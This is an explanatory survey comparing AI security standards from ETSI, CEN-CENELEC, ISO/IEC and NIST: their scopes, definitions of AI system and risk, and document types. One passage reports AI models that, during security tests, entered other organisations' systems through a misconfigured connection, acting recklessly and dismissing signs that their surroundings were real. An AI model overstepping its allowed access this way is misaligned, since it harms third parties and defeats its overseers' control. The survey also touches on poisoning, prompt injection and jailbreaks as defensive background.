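# Standards for securing AI systems: scope, terms, roles and legal status across standards bodies

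## The bodies that write AI security standards and the documents they publish

AI security standards set out how organisations should protect AI systems from attack. Committees of engineers, company representatives and officials write them, mostly by consensus. Organisations follow them by choice, because a contract requires it, or to show that they comply with a law. In the strict sense, a standard comes from a recognised standards body and has passed that body's approval procedure, but people in the field often also use the word for guidelines and codes of practice issued by government agencies. As of December 2026, the main documents come from European bodies (ETSI, and CEN together with CENELEC), the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the American and British governments.

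Standards for securing AI exist because machine learning gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. If programmers wrote rules by hand for telling photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves, an attacker would need a mistake in the code or a stolen password, and the programmers could correct the faulty line. A machine-learning model has no such lines, because its developers supply thousands of labelled photographs and the training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the answers are mostly right. An attacker who adds wrongly labelled dogs to those photographs changes the program's behaviour without touching its code. Another attacker, who can only submit photographs to the finished program, can search for a change of a few pixels that makes it label a dog as a wolf. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a survey for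 the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, compares this second attack to an optical illusion. It attributes the weakness to machine learning itself: the range of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively, the model's workings are opaque, and a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Repair is also difficult, because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

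### How to read a standard

That last warning comes from ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). At 16 pages, it is short enough to use as an example.

It helps to read the scope clause first, because the rest of the document applies only within it. ETSI's scope clause covers AI models and systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI, but excludes academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them. For example, it covers a hospital that installs a diagnostic system, but not a doctoral student who trains a network for a thesis and then deletes it.

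The references follow in two lists. A user needs the normative references to apply the standard, while the informative references only help with understanding. ETSI's EN 304 223 has no normative references and 25 informative ones, so an organisation can follow it without opening any other document. Where an entry names a particular edition, only that edition counts. The ETSI standard, dated December 2025, cites the 2023 edition of the American taxonomy of attacks, which the taxonomy's publisher had replaced nine months earlier.

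The definitions hold only "for the purposes of the present document", so two standards can define the same word differently without either being wrong. Drafters often borrow a definition and note its source and any change. One such note appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, describes an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment. In a standard, "may" grants permission, so the draft changes the word to "can", which expresses possibility, and adds that not every AI system has this ability.

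The two other main verbs are "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation. ETSI forbids "must" except in direct quotation, which keeps a standard's own requirements separate from legal duties. EN 304 223 divides its 13 principles into 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". For example, whoever deploys a system *shall* test it beforehand and *should* use independent security testers, so a company can test with its own staff and still conform, but it cannot skip the test. Three of the four provisions on monitoring a running system and four of the five on human oversight are recommendations, so the standard is much less demanding in those areas than its list of principles suggests.

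Even requirements worded with "shall" can leave room for discretion. Developers shall provide security patches "where possible", and operators shall take cost and their own risk tolerance into account when choosing controls.

Normative text is what a user must follow to claim conformity, and informative text only explains. Each annex is labelled as one or the other, but the label is easy to miss. In prEN 18282, the first three annexes are informative and cover guidance, examples and related standards, but Annex D, on assets specific to AI, is normative. A reader who treated all the annexes as background would miss some of the requirements.

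### Who writes them

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is based in Sophia Antipolis, France. Companies, public authorities and research organisations join it directly. Its work on AI security began in 2019 with a "pre-standardisation" group that wrote reports but set no requirements. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, recalls that there was then no common understanding of what an attack on AI was. A full technical committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), took over the work and first met in December 2023. By May 2025 it had 16 publications. Cadzow, who chairs the committee, also reports that ETSI was not invited to write the standards that the European Commission wanted for the AI Act.

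That job went to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. Their members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees from 34 countries, including seven outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Companies normally take part through their national body. In Luxembourg, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), 28 delegates sit on the national AI commission, which gives them access to both the European and the international committees. The European committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), and its working group 5 drafts the cybersecurity standard. In July 2026 JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in preparation.

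CEN and CENELEC also have an older joint committee for cybersecurity, JTC 13. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues wrote that JTC 13 dealt with protection against attack, while JTC 21, the AI committee, dealt with the wider qualities that make AI trustworthy. JTC 21 nevertheless became responsible for the cybersecurity standard.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, have national members from around the world and share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 27 is responsible for security, and SC 27's working group 4 began the international standard on attacks against AI systems in 2022. Another subcommittee, SC 42, is responsible for artificial intelligence. It wrote the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2026, Portail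 Qualité counted 44 published SC 42 documents and 48 in development. CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European ones, so international work often reaches Europe this way.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency and has no member countries or companies to vote on its texts. Its staff write guidance with outside co-authors and ask the public for comments. Other governments issue guidance through their security agencies or ministries; ETSI's reference list includes British, German and Australian examples. The British government went furthest towards a standard. It led an international consultation and turned the results into a code of practice, on which ETSI based its own document, as Cadzow explains. The definition of end-users in EN 304 223 still reflects this origin, because it refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code", which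 the standard never introduces.

Some organisations matter mainly because standards bodies draw on their material. OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, runs the AI Exchange, an online collection of threats and countermeasures. ETSI cites it under ten of the 13 principles. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI and ways to counter them, which ETSI cites under five. ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations telecommunications agency, also works on AI, but none of ETSI's 25 references is an ITU-T document.

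The standards bodies also borrow from each other. CEN-CENELEC took its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from a draft of the ISO/IEC standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists informing other standards as one of its purposes. Agreement between two of these documents is therefore weaker evidence of a settled view than it looks, since one committee may have copied from the other.

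### The types of document

The letters in front of a number show what kind of document it is.

- A technical report (TR) surveys or explains a subject and sets no requirements. ETSI's implementation guide to EN 304 223, TR 104 128, is one.
- A technical specification (TS) can set requirements, but the body approves it by a lighter procedure than a full standard. EN 304 223 began as one in April 2025, with the number TS 104 223. ISO and IEC use the form too, for instance in ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026), a text of 19 pages.
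- A European Standard (EN) is a standard that ETSI, CEN or CENELEC adopts after national bodies have commented and voted. CEN and CENELEC mark a draft with "prEN".
- A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the Commission has requested for the application of EU law; it can help a maker to prove compliance.
- An International Standard rests on agreement among the national members of ISO, IEC or both. ISO (2026) lists the stages before it as committee draft (CD), draft International Standard (DIS) and final draft (FDIS).
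- A code of practice or a guideline comes from a government or an agency, and its authors can revise it without a vote of national bodies.

A document's prefix does not show whether it contains requirements. ISO/IEC 27090 is a full International Standard, but it contains guidance rather than requirements. It describes threats, their consequences and how to detect and mitigate them. EN 304 223, by contrast, contains dozens of requirements.

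### The main documents in December 2026

| Document | Issued by | Date and status | Type and length | Intended users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, TC SAI | December 2025, version 2.1.1 | European Standard, 16 pages | Developers and operators of AI systems, and those who control the data | Baseline security requirements from design to disposal |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | ISO and IEC, JTC 1/SC 27 | 14 October 2026, first edition | International Standard; 46 pages as a draft in 2025 | Organisations of any size that develop or use AI | Guidance on AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them |
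| prEN 18282 | CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 | May 2026, draft sent out for enquiry | Draft European Standard, about 55 pages | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Support for the cybersecurity article of the EU AI Act |
| AI 100-2e2025 | NIST | March 2025 | Report with voluntary guidelines | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Common names for attacks and countermeasures |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | December 2025, preliminary draft | Draft guidelines | Organisations that adopt AI or face attackers who use it | Application of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI |
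| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | January 2025 | Voluntary code | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Baseline security principles, later the basis of ETSI's standard |

EN 304 223 covers five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For most principles, it names the groups mainly responsible. Two companion documents supplement it. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement the provisions, and TS 104 216 gives guidance on checking a system against them.

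The newest of the six, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is organized by threat. According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (IsecT, 2026), a consultancy's commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each, and its annexes match attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they hit. Unlike ETSI's text, ISO and IEC standards and their drafts usually cost money. The German publisher DIN Media priced the 46-page draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), at 76.70 euros.

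prEN 18282 is the one text in the table that its authors wrote to support a particular article of law. A provider works through it in order, from the circumstances in which the system will run, by way of vulnerabilities and threats, to the risks that matter. The measures come after that. For data poisoning and four other groups of threats, the draft sorts them under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Clauses on testing and documentation complete the sequence. The cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. Anyone who builds a compliance programme on the May 2026 text is betting on its surviving the enquiry.

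NIST's AI 100-2 is a reference work with an index and a glossary. NIST (2025) planned to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition is still current. NIST's Cyber AI Profile has a wider scope than the other documents in the table because it covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attackers who use AI. The draft profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions on the text in April and May but has not yet published a final version.

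NIST has renamed the profile on its project page to *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but the draft keeps the old title. The profile's subject has not changed.

### What was missing in 2023

Four of the six documents in the table are less than thirteen months old. When Bezombes and colleagues surveyed the field for ENISA in March 2023, the AI Act was still a proposal and the text that became ISO/IEC 27090 was at the preparatory stage. They cited an inventory of more than 250 AI standards documents, which they thought was incomplete. They also found it almost impossible to see the contents of drafts from many of the organisations involved, so they could judge those drafts only by title.

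They started from the position that AI is essentially software, so general standards for information security and quality management, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, already deal with much of the risk, provided that someone explains how to apply them. They gave data poisoning as an example. It is a form of data manipulation, which software quality standards have long dealt with, but an engineer who searches those standards for "poisoning" will not find the word. Much of what was missing in 2023 was therefore guidance on how the terms in existing standards apply to AI.

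The remaining gaps required more than adapting existing standards to AI. Existing standards had little on how to trace data and model components through a system's life, although developers routinely take both from third parties. Metrics and test procedures for machine learning were incomplete. For some attacks, research had not produced defences stable enough to standardise. Systems that keep learning while in use were also difficult to cover, because someone would have to check the incoming data in real time. No standard adequately described the skills needed to audit, test or certify an AI system. The survey's first recommendation was a common terminology, on the grounds that the first danger to cybersecurity would be "not understanding each other".

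Committees have since worked on most of these points, with uneven results. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from and recommends that they record the address and date of each source. prEN 18282 has a clause on testing, including tests for resistance to poisoning. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers auditors, but it applies to bodies that certify an organisation's management of AI, and a well-run organisation can still ship a system that is easy to attack. JTC 21's framework for assessing AI systems themselves, prEN 18285, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

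Standards bodies have converged least on terminology. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC published different definitions of an AI system within six months of each other, with CEN-CENELEC following the AI Act.

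## What counts as AI security

The bodies also disagree about what counts as AI security. For example, only some of their documents treat the use of a stolen password to break into a company's AI system as an AI security problem. The documents define their scope as follows.

- EN 304 223, from ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI considers AI security "a subset of cybersecurity" and uses the term for any cybersecurity issue within the scope of the provisions.
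- prEN 18282, the CEN-CENELEC draft, covers organisational and technical solutions for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its introduction restricts it to matters specific to AI.
- The international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems.
- The Cyber AI Profile, which Megas and colleagues drafted for NIST, also takes in the use of AI by defenders and by attackers.

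### Where ordinary security ends

ETSI's wording is partly circular. It defines AI security as the cybersecurity issues that the provisions deal with, so readers have to go through the provisions to find out what it includes. Many of them would suit any software company. Developers and System Operators (ETSI's term for organisations that deploy or maintain a system) shall review their access controls, keep an inventory of their assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and test a plan for handling incidents. ETSI also requires organisations to include AI in their cybersecurity training programme, which assumes that they already have one. The introduction explains why AI needs special attention, with examples such as data poisoning and instructions hidden in material that a system reads. But the provisions go well beyond those examples and also cover the stolen password.

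The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity requirements for the supporting infrastructure, which leaves the stolen password to other standards. The scope clause contains no such exclusion. It refers to "ensuring the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems", so someone who read only that clause would expect the standard to cover passwords and servers. CEN-CENELEC's project abstract is clearer, describing the document as being about cybersecurity specifically for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". The introduction to a European Standard is not binding, so the drafters would do well to move the exclusion into the scope clause before publication.

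The line between AI security and conventional cybersecurity is also hard to find. The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", so readers have to infer what "AI-specific" means from later clauses on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and from the normative annex on AI-specific assets. Some ordinary measures reappear in a different annex, which is only informative. It recommends good software engineering practice and including AI in the organisation's general information security management system.

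ISO and IEC narrowed their standard while writing it. When Bezombes and colleagues listed the project in 2023, its title referred to "security threats and failures". The 2025 draft from ISO/IEC dropped "failures" from the title but kept it in the scope clause. The final scope replaces "failures" with "compromises" and adds the words "specific to". A compromise normally means that somebody has got past a system's protection, whereas a failure can also result from a programming error or a power cut. The words "specific to" exclude dangers that an AI system shares with any other software. This exclusion is less strict than CEN-CENELEC's. One annex covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and ISO's own abstract, which *ISO/IEC 27090* reproduces, adds that established cybersecurity practices "remain essential".

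Megas and colleagues divide NIST's Cyber AI Profile into three areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, of which only Secure matches the subject of the other three documents. Secure is about protecting AI systems, their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on. An electricity company that balances its grid with AI would start with this area. Defend is about using AI in security work, for example to sort real threats from false alarms. Thwart is about attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails, and it concerns even a company with no AI of its own. Bezombes and colleagues described much the same division in 2023 and confined their survey to the protection of AI systems.

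The profile adds to the cybersecurity programme it assumes an organisation already has. Anything beyond cybersecurity is out of scope. The draft does not yet have a glossary, and readers at a January 2026 workshop raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

### The case for a separate standard

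The argument for a standard that covers only AI-specific security runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems that learn from data have weaknesses that ordinary software does not have.
2. General security standards do not tell an organisation how to find and treat those weaknesses.
3. General standards already deal well enough with everything else, such as passwords, networks and servers.
4. An AI standard that repeated their content would be longer and might contradict them.
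5. **So:** an AI security standard should contain the AI-specific part and nothing more.

CEN-CENELEC covers much of this in the introduction to prEN 18282, which describes the new opportunities AI gives attackers and leaves infrastructure to existing standards. The introduction only implies the point about repetition.

Hardly anyone disputes that learning systems have weaknesses of their own. Megas and colleagues add that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so they are difficult to fix even once found. The claim that general standards are inadequate for AI is weaker. If Bezombes and colleagues were right that existing standards mostly need explaining for AI, a guide to them with a list of additions might be enough.

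General standards may cover passwords, networks and servers, but the organisation that builds the AI system may not apply them. The main objection is that a single attack can exploit weaknesses covered by different standards. Suppose that someone steals an administrator's password, opens the store of training photographs and relabels some of the dogs as wolves. The theft is a matter for conventional cybersecurity and the relabelling is data poisoning, but both are part of one attack. A provider that had followed only an AI-specific standard might check its photographs carefully and still keep them behind a weak password. Conventional measures can also limit the damage from attacks on AI-specific weaknesses. For example, an email with hidden instructions can lead an AI assistant to send out files that it has permission to open, and tighter limits on the assistant's access would contain the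 damage.

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 is intended for use with other harmonised standards for the AI Act, and it states that conventional requirements continue to apply, so a provider with a weak password would still have work to do. An AI standard need not repeat all of ISO/IEC 27001. But although prEN 18282 notes that threats can exploit weaknesses in an AI system's "supporting infrastructure", it has no normative references, and a provider can conform to it without opening a general security standard. A customer therefore cannot infer from conformity that a system's passwords are secure.

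An AI-specific standard can still be worth writing even though, as the objection shows, it is not enough by itself. The narrow document avoids a lot of duplication for a provider whose security department already works to ISO/IEC 27001. A small company that will read only one document is probably better off with ETSI's. Because ETSI's document is broad, it lacks detail. On access control, for example, ETSI tells organisations to identify "appropriate measures" and leaves the choice to them.

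### Safety, robustness and privacy

Security is about people who try to make a system do something it should not, or to get something out of it that they should not have. Safety is about harm, whatever the cause. Robustness is the ability to keep working properly when inputs or conditions are unusual, and privacy is about what happens to information about people. These categories overlap. If a driverless car misreads a stop sign because of mud, the car has a robustness problem and, when it fails to stop, a safety problem. If someone put stickers on the sign to cause the misreading, it is also a security problem.

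The difference between robustness and security affects how engineers test. For robustness, they can photograph a large sample of dirty and damaged signs and count the system's errors. The error count is a poor measure of security, because attackers search for a pattern that works rather than picking signs at random. A system that reads nearly every muddy sign correctly may still fail every time on that pattern.

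Bezombes and colleagues distinguished a narrow meaning of AI cybersecurity from a broad one. The narrow meaning is protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping data and models secret, correct and accessible to the people entitled to use them. The broad meaning adds qualities such as accuracy, transparency, robustness and human oversight. They adopted the narrow meaning but thought the two could not be completely separated, since someone who watches a system for ordinary mistakes may also notice the effects of an attack.

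prEN 18282 stays fairly close to the narrow meaning. CEN-CENELEC makes clear that it does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. ETSI crosses the line several times. It requires systems that withstand unexpected inputs and system failure as well as attacks, which is robustness, and it devotes one of its 13 principles to human responsibility. It also requires System Operators to tell users where and how their data will be used. That is a privacy duty, and it applies even if no attacker ever turns up.

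### When one word means both

English has separate words for safety and security, but many languages do not. German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both, so the Chinese phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean AI safety or AI security, and only the rest of a document shows which one its drafters meant. Translating the phrase as "AI security" in a scope clause limits the clause to attacks, while "AI safety" includes accidents but may exclude attacks. More specific terms reduce the ambiguity, such as German *Cybersicherheit* (cybersecurity), which appears in the German title of prEN 18282, and Chinese *wangluo anquan* (literally "network security").

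Translation can change a standard's apparent scope, as it does for ISO/IEC 27090. In the German catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC final draft of June 2026, the English title refers to "threats and compromises", but the German title still refers to *Sicherheitsbedrohungen und Fehlern* (security threats and errors, or failures). A German engineer relying on the title would expect guidance on accidental faults, which the English title no longer mentions.

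An error in the Slovene scope clause of prEN 18282 could do more than make a catalogue misleading. CEN-CENELEC has three official versions, in English, French and German, and a national member's translation into its own language has the same status once the member notifies the central office. The error would then be as official as the English wording.

### Two meanings of risk

CEN-CENELEC defines risk twice in prEN 18282. The general definition, from the AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition of "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" is adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. It combines the probability of an incident with the size of the resulting loss or disruption. The two definitions measure different things. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health or fundamental rights, which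 is harm to people, while a note on cybersecurity risk mentions harm "to an organization".

In one hypothetical attack on a hospital, someone poisons the training data of the system that decides which patients to see first, so that it underrates chest pain in women. The system keeps running and the hospital notices nothing for months, but patients may die. In another, someone overloads the AI system that plans staff rotas, and the hospital has to plan them on paper for a weekend. This causes considerable disruption but little harm to patients. A provider that ranks risks by harm to people will put the poisoning far ahead, while one that ranks them by disruption to the organisation may put the rota attack first.

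The definition of risk matters because providers decide which cybersecurity risks are relevant before choosing their security measures. They can then use the results in their overall risk management under the AI Act, which focuses on harm. A provider could read "loss" as including loss of life, which would bring the definitions closer together, but the note about organisations weighs against that reading. The drafters warn that other EU laws use "slightly different definitions of risk", though the difference is more than slight in the hospital example.

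ETSI defines risk assessment more broadly than most risk standards do. In most standards, an assessment ends with a judgement about which risks matter, and treating them is a separate step. ETSI's definition is "identifying, analysing and mitigating" potential threats, including threats to a system's functionality. This affects, for example, the requirement to assess the risks of the permissions that an AI system receives on other systems. A company used to the ordinary meaning could list the risks and believe that it had complied, when under ETSI's definition it also has to reduce them. ETSI itself seems to use the ordinary meaning elsewhere. For models with poor documentation or security, it requires both "mitigating controls" and a risk assessment, although its definition of assessment already includes mitigation.

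### Four cases near the edge

The table applies the four scopes to cases that are harder than a stolen password. Several of the answers are matters of interpretation.

| Case | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Cyber AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paying user talks a model past its rules | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| An accidental fault, with no attacker | Partly covered | Unclear | Mostly outside | Partly covered |
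| An employee leaks model weights | Covered | Probably outside | Partly covered | Covered |
| An AI agent enters outside systems during a test | Partly covered | Outside | Outside | Partly covered |

Only prEN 18282 raises doubt about whether a paying user can count as an attacker. The CEN-CENELEC document defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties". A customer with a contract is not obviously a third party, and someone who gets a chatbot to ignore its rules for fun is hardly malicious. The introduction's phrase, "unauthorized third parties", fits a little better, because the customer is allowed to use the system but not in this way. Another definition probably does cover such users, since it describes an attack in which somebody directly instructs a system to depart from its intended use, and the accompanying note refers to "user-provided inputs".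 ETSI avoids the problem by defining an adversarial attack by what the person does to the model, without mentioning motive or contract. It also recommends that Developers check whether a model's outputs give users "unintended influence over the system".

An accidental fault might be a contractor's script that swaps two labels in the training data. ETSI requires checks and "sanitisation" of data, and it defines sanitisation to include removing errors as well as malicious content, so the swapped labels are covered. Its requirements might not cover an accident unrelated to data or to the system's resistance to failure. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, the swap falls outside the definition of cybersecurity because no third party has attempted anything. But the draft defines an incident as any event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, with or without an attacker,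 and wrong labels damage integrity. Since the draft bases cybersecurity risk on incidents, a provider would have to count the swapped labels as a cybersecurity risk even though preventing them is not cybersecurity.

ISO/IEC 27090 applied more clearly to this case when its scope still included "failures". The published standard largely disregards accidents, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*. A blog post by the same consultancy, *AI security standard 27090* (IsecT, 2026), criticises the final draft for this and for giving too little attention to insiders and to harm beyond the organisation that owns the system. The criticism is fair if the standard is expected to cover AI risk in general, but a security standard can reasonably limit its scope to deliberate attacks because organisations have other standards for quality and safety. The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, falls between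 these two scopes, since it includes data quality among the tasks of security staff but excludes everything beyond cybersecurity.

Model weights are the numbers that training has set, and someone who has them can usually run a copy of the model. Suppose an employee with access to the weights copies them to a memory stick and gives it to a competitor. ETSI requires proportionate protection wherever weights could be confidential, regardless of how they might get out or who might take them. The case fits CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 poorly, because the draft refers to third parties and the employee is not one in any ordinary sense. The draft also counts the extraction of model parameters as a confidentiality attack, but a note describes such attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, and copying a file to a memory stick involves none of these. ISO/IEC 27090 covers model theft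 but has little on insiders. The Cyber AI Profile lists models among the components to protect and, under Defend, suggests AI tools for spotting insider threats.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four real examples of the remaining case. During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models attacked and entered systems that belonged to other organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No outsider had manipulated them. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real.

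The definition of cybersecurity in prEN 18282 does not fit these events, because it concerns attempts to alter an AI system, and here the AI system was the intruder. The events were not "incidents" in the draft's sense either, because the damage was to other people's systems. ISO/IEC 27090 has the same limit, since it describes its subject as threats to AI that concern the system's owner. The events would still count as risk in the AI Act's sense if somebody came to harm. The Cyber AI Profile is more useful to the victims than to the developer. Its Thwart focus area prepares organisations for attacks by people who use AI, and many of the same defences should work when no person has directed the attack.

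Among the requirements on developers, ETSI's come closest to covering these incidents. ETSI requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, and to separate development environments by technical means. The fit is loose because neither provision mentions testing environments and nobody had granted these models permission to enter anything. Still, isolation is the right kind of measure. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such isolation is conventional cybersecurity, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards. Anthropic also holds that a model should behave properly when such barriers fail, but a security standard can do much less to ensure that.

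## What counts as an AI system, and which systems are covered

Before applying any of these standards, an organisation has to decide whether its product is an AI system. There are two competing definitions. One comes from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), and ETSI repeats it word for word in EN 304 223. The other comes from the EU AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC uses it almost unchanged in prEN 18282.

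| Element | EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 22989 | prEN 18282 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "engineered system" | "machine-based system" |
| Independence from people | Not mentioned | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Possible but not necessary |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Origin of the outputs | The system "generates" them | The system "infers" from its input how to generate them |
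| Examples of outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Effect of the outputs | Not mentioned | They can influence "physical or virtual environments" |

Most of these elements will never decide a borderline case, because all software is engineered and runs on a machine, and almost any output influences some environment. Even a system that forms its own goals meets the "human-defined" element, because somebody will have started it for some purpose. For example, a news site's recommendation program may learn from clicks to favour alarming headlines, though nobody asked it to. That is an implicit objective in the AI Act's sense. The program also fits ETSI's definition, because the site's owner wanted clicks.

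The AI Act refers only to "varying levels" of autonomy, so a low level is enough. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. Autonomy would matter more if drafters used the word that way, because hardly any product would qualify.

That leaves inference, which appears only in the AI Act's definition.

### A filter written by hand

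Suppose a bank employee writes 40 rules for sorting email. One of them quarantines any message from outside the bank that mentions a wire transfer. The program that applies these rules has never learned anything from data.

The filter meets every element of ETSI's definition, since it is an engineered system that produces decisions for an objective the bank has set. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales would qualify too. The definition excludes neither, although the drafters probably did not mean to include them, since ETSI's introduction contrasts AI with "traditional software". ISO/IEC adds a note, which ETSI omits, that such a system can use techniques related to artificial intelligence to develop a model. The note is not much help, because ISO/IEC defines artificial intelligence circularly, as the research and development of AI systems.

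The filter is probably not an AI system under prEN 18282, because the employee worked out how to produce the outputs and the program only carries out the instructions. Recital 12 of the AI Act supports this reading by excluding systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people. But CEN-CENELEC also borrows ISO/IEC's definition of inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and a note lists "a rule" among the possible premises. Under that definition, the filter infers that it should quarantine a message. The AI Act's meaning should take precedence in a standard written to support the Act, but a short note in the draft would remove the doubt.

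An expert system, such as a program that combines several hundred rules supplied by cardiologists to suggest a diagnosis, is harder to classify. ISO/IEC defines an expert system as a type of AI system, and its life-cycle standard, ISO/IEC 5338 (*Information technology*, 2023), covers "heuristic systems" as well as machine learning. Recital 12 accepts programs that infer from encoded knowledge, so rules written by people do not automatically keep a program outside prEN 18282. The classification seems to depend on whether the program works out the steps to its answer or follows steps its author set. It is hard to say how many rules, or how much chaining between them, would make the bank's filter an expert system.

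If the bank replaced the 40 rules with a model trained on old messages, the filter would be an AI system under both definitions.

### The American definitions and the change of name

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 describes an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives. This definition does not require people to define the objectives. NIST adapted the wording from ISO/IEC 22989 and from a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

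The definition in US law is older and a little narrower. It describes a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The list omits content, so a chatbot's essay fits only if it counts as a prediction. ISO/IEC uses "prediction" that broadly, and gives translated text and synthetic images as examples.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". According to a law firm's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (Wiley, 2026), the order applies to new reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

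The legal definition of AI has not changed. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, uses that definition for "super intelligence". A federal document can therefore class a trained spam filter as "super intelligence". Outside federal documents, the term typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

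A new legal definition may follow, though Congress would have to enact it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft the definition.

Wiley warns that federal terminology could diverge from the terms in international standards. Federal wording is already inconsistent. NIST had renamed its topic page on AI "Super intelligence" by 30 September, but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI". For now, the main effect is that people looking for documents have to search under both names.

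### Models and systems

An AI system includes a model, which turns input into output, and whatever else makes the model usable. CEN-CENELEC describes an AI model as part of an AI system, together with components such as data processing and interfaces. ETSI's document has "AI Models and Systems" in its title but defines only a "machine learning model", as a "mathematical construct" that produces an inference or prediction. ISO/IEC defines a model as any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a thing or process, which is broad enough to include an architect's scale model.

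The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a company trains a language model and puts the weights on a public website, with no chat window and no particular use in mind, it has released a model but not yet an AI system under CEN-CENELEC's definitions. The model is also not high-risk, because that depends mainly on what a system is for. The company is therefore outside the scope of prEN 18282.

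Six months later, a recruitment firm builds the model into software that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use, and the firm becomes the provider of an AI system. It has to consider threats including model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component. The firm can test how the model behaves, but it cannot inspect training data that the company never published. The standard does not apply to the company, which was in the best position to prevent poisoning. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The draft's definition of a provider mentions their developers, but its scope clause covers only systems.

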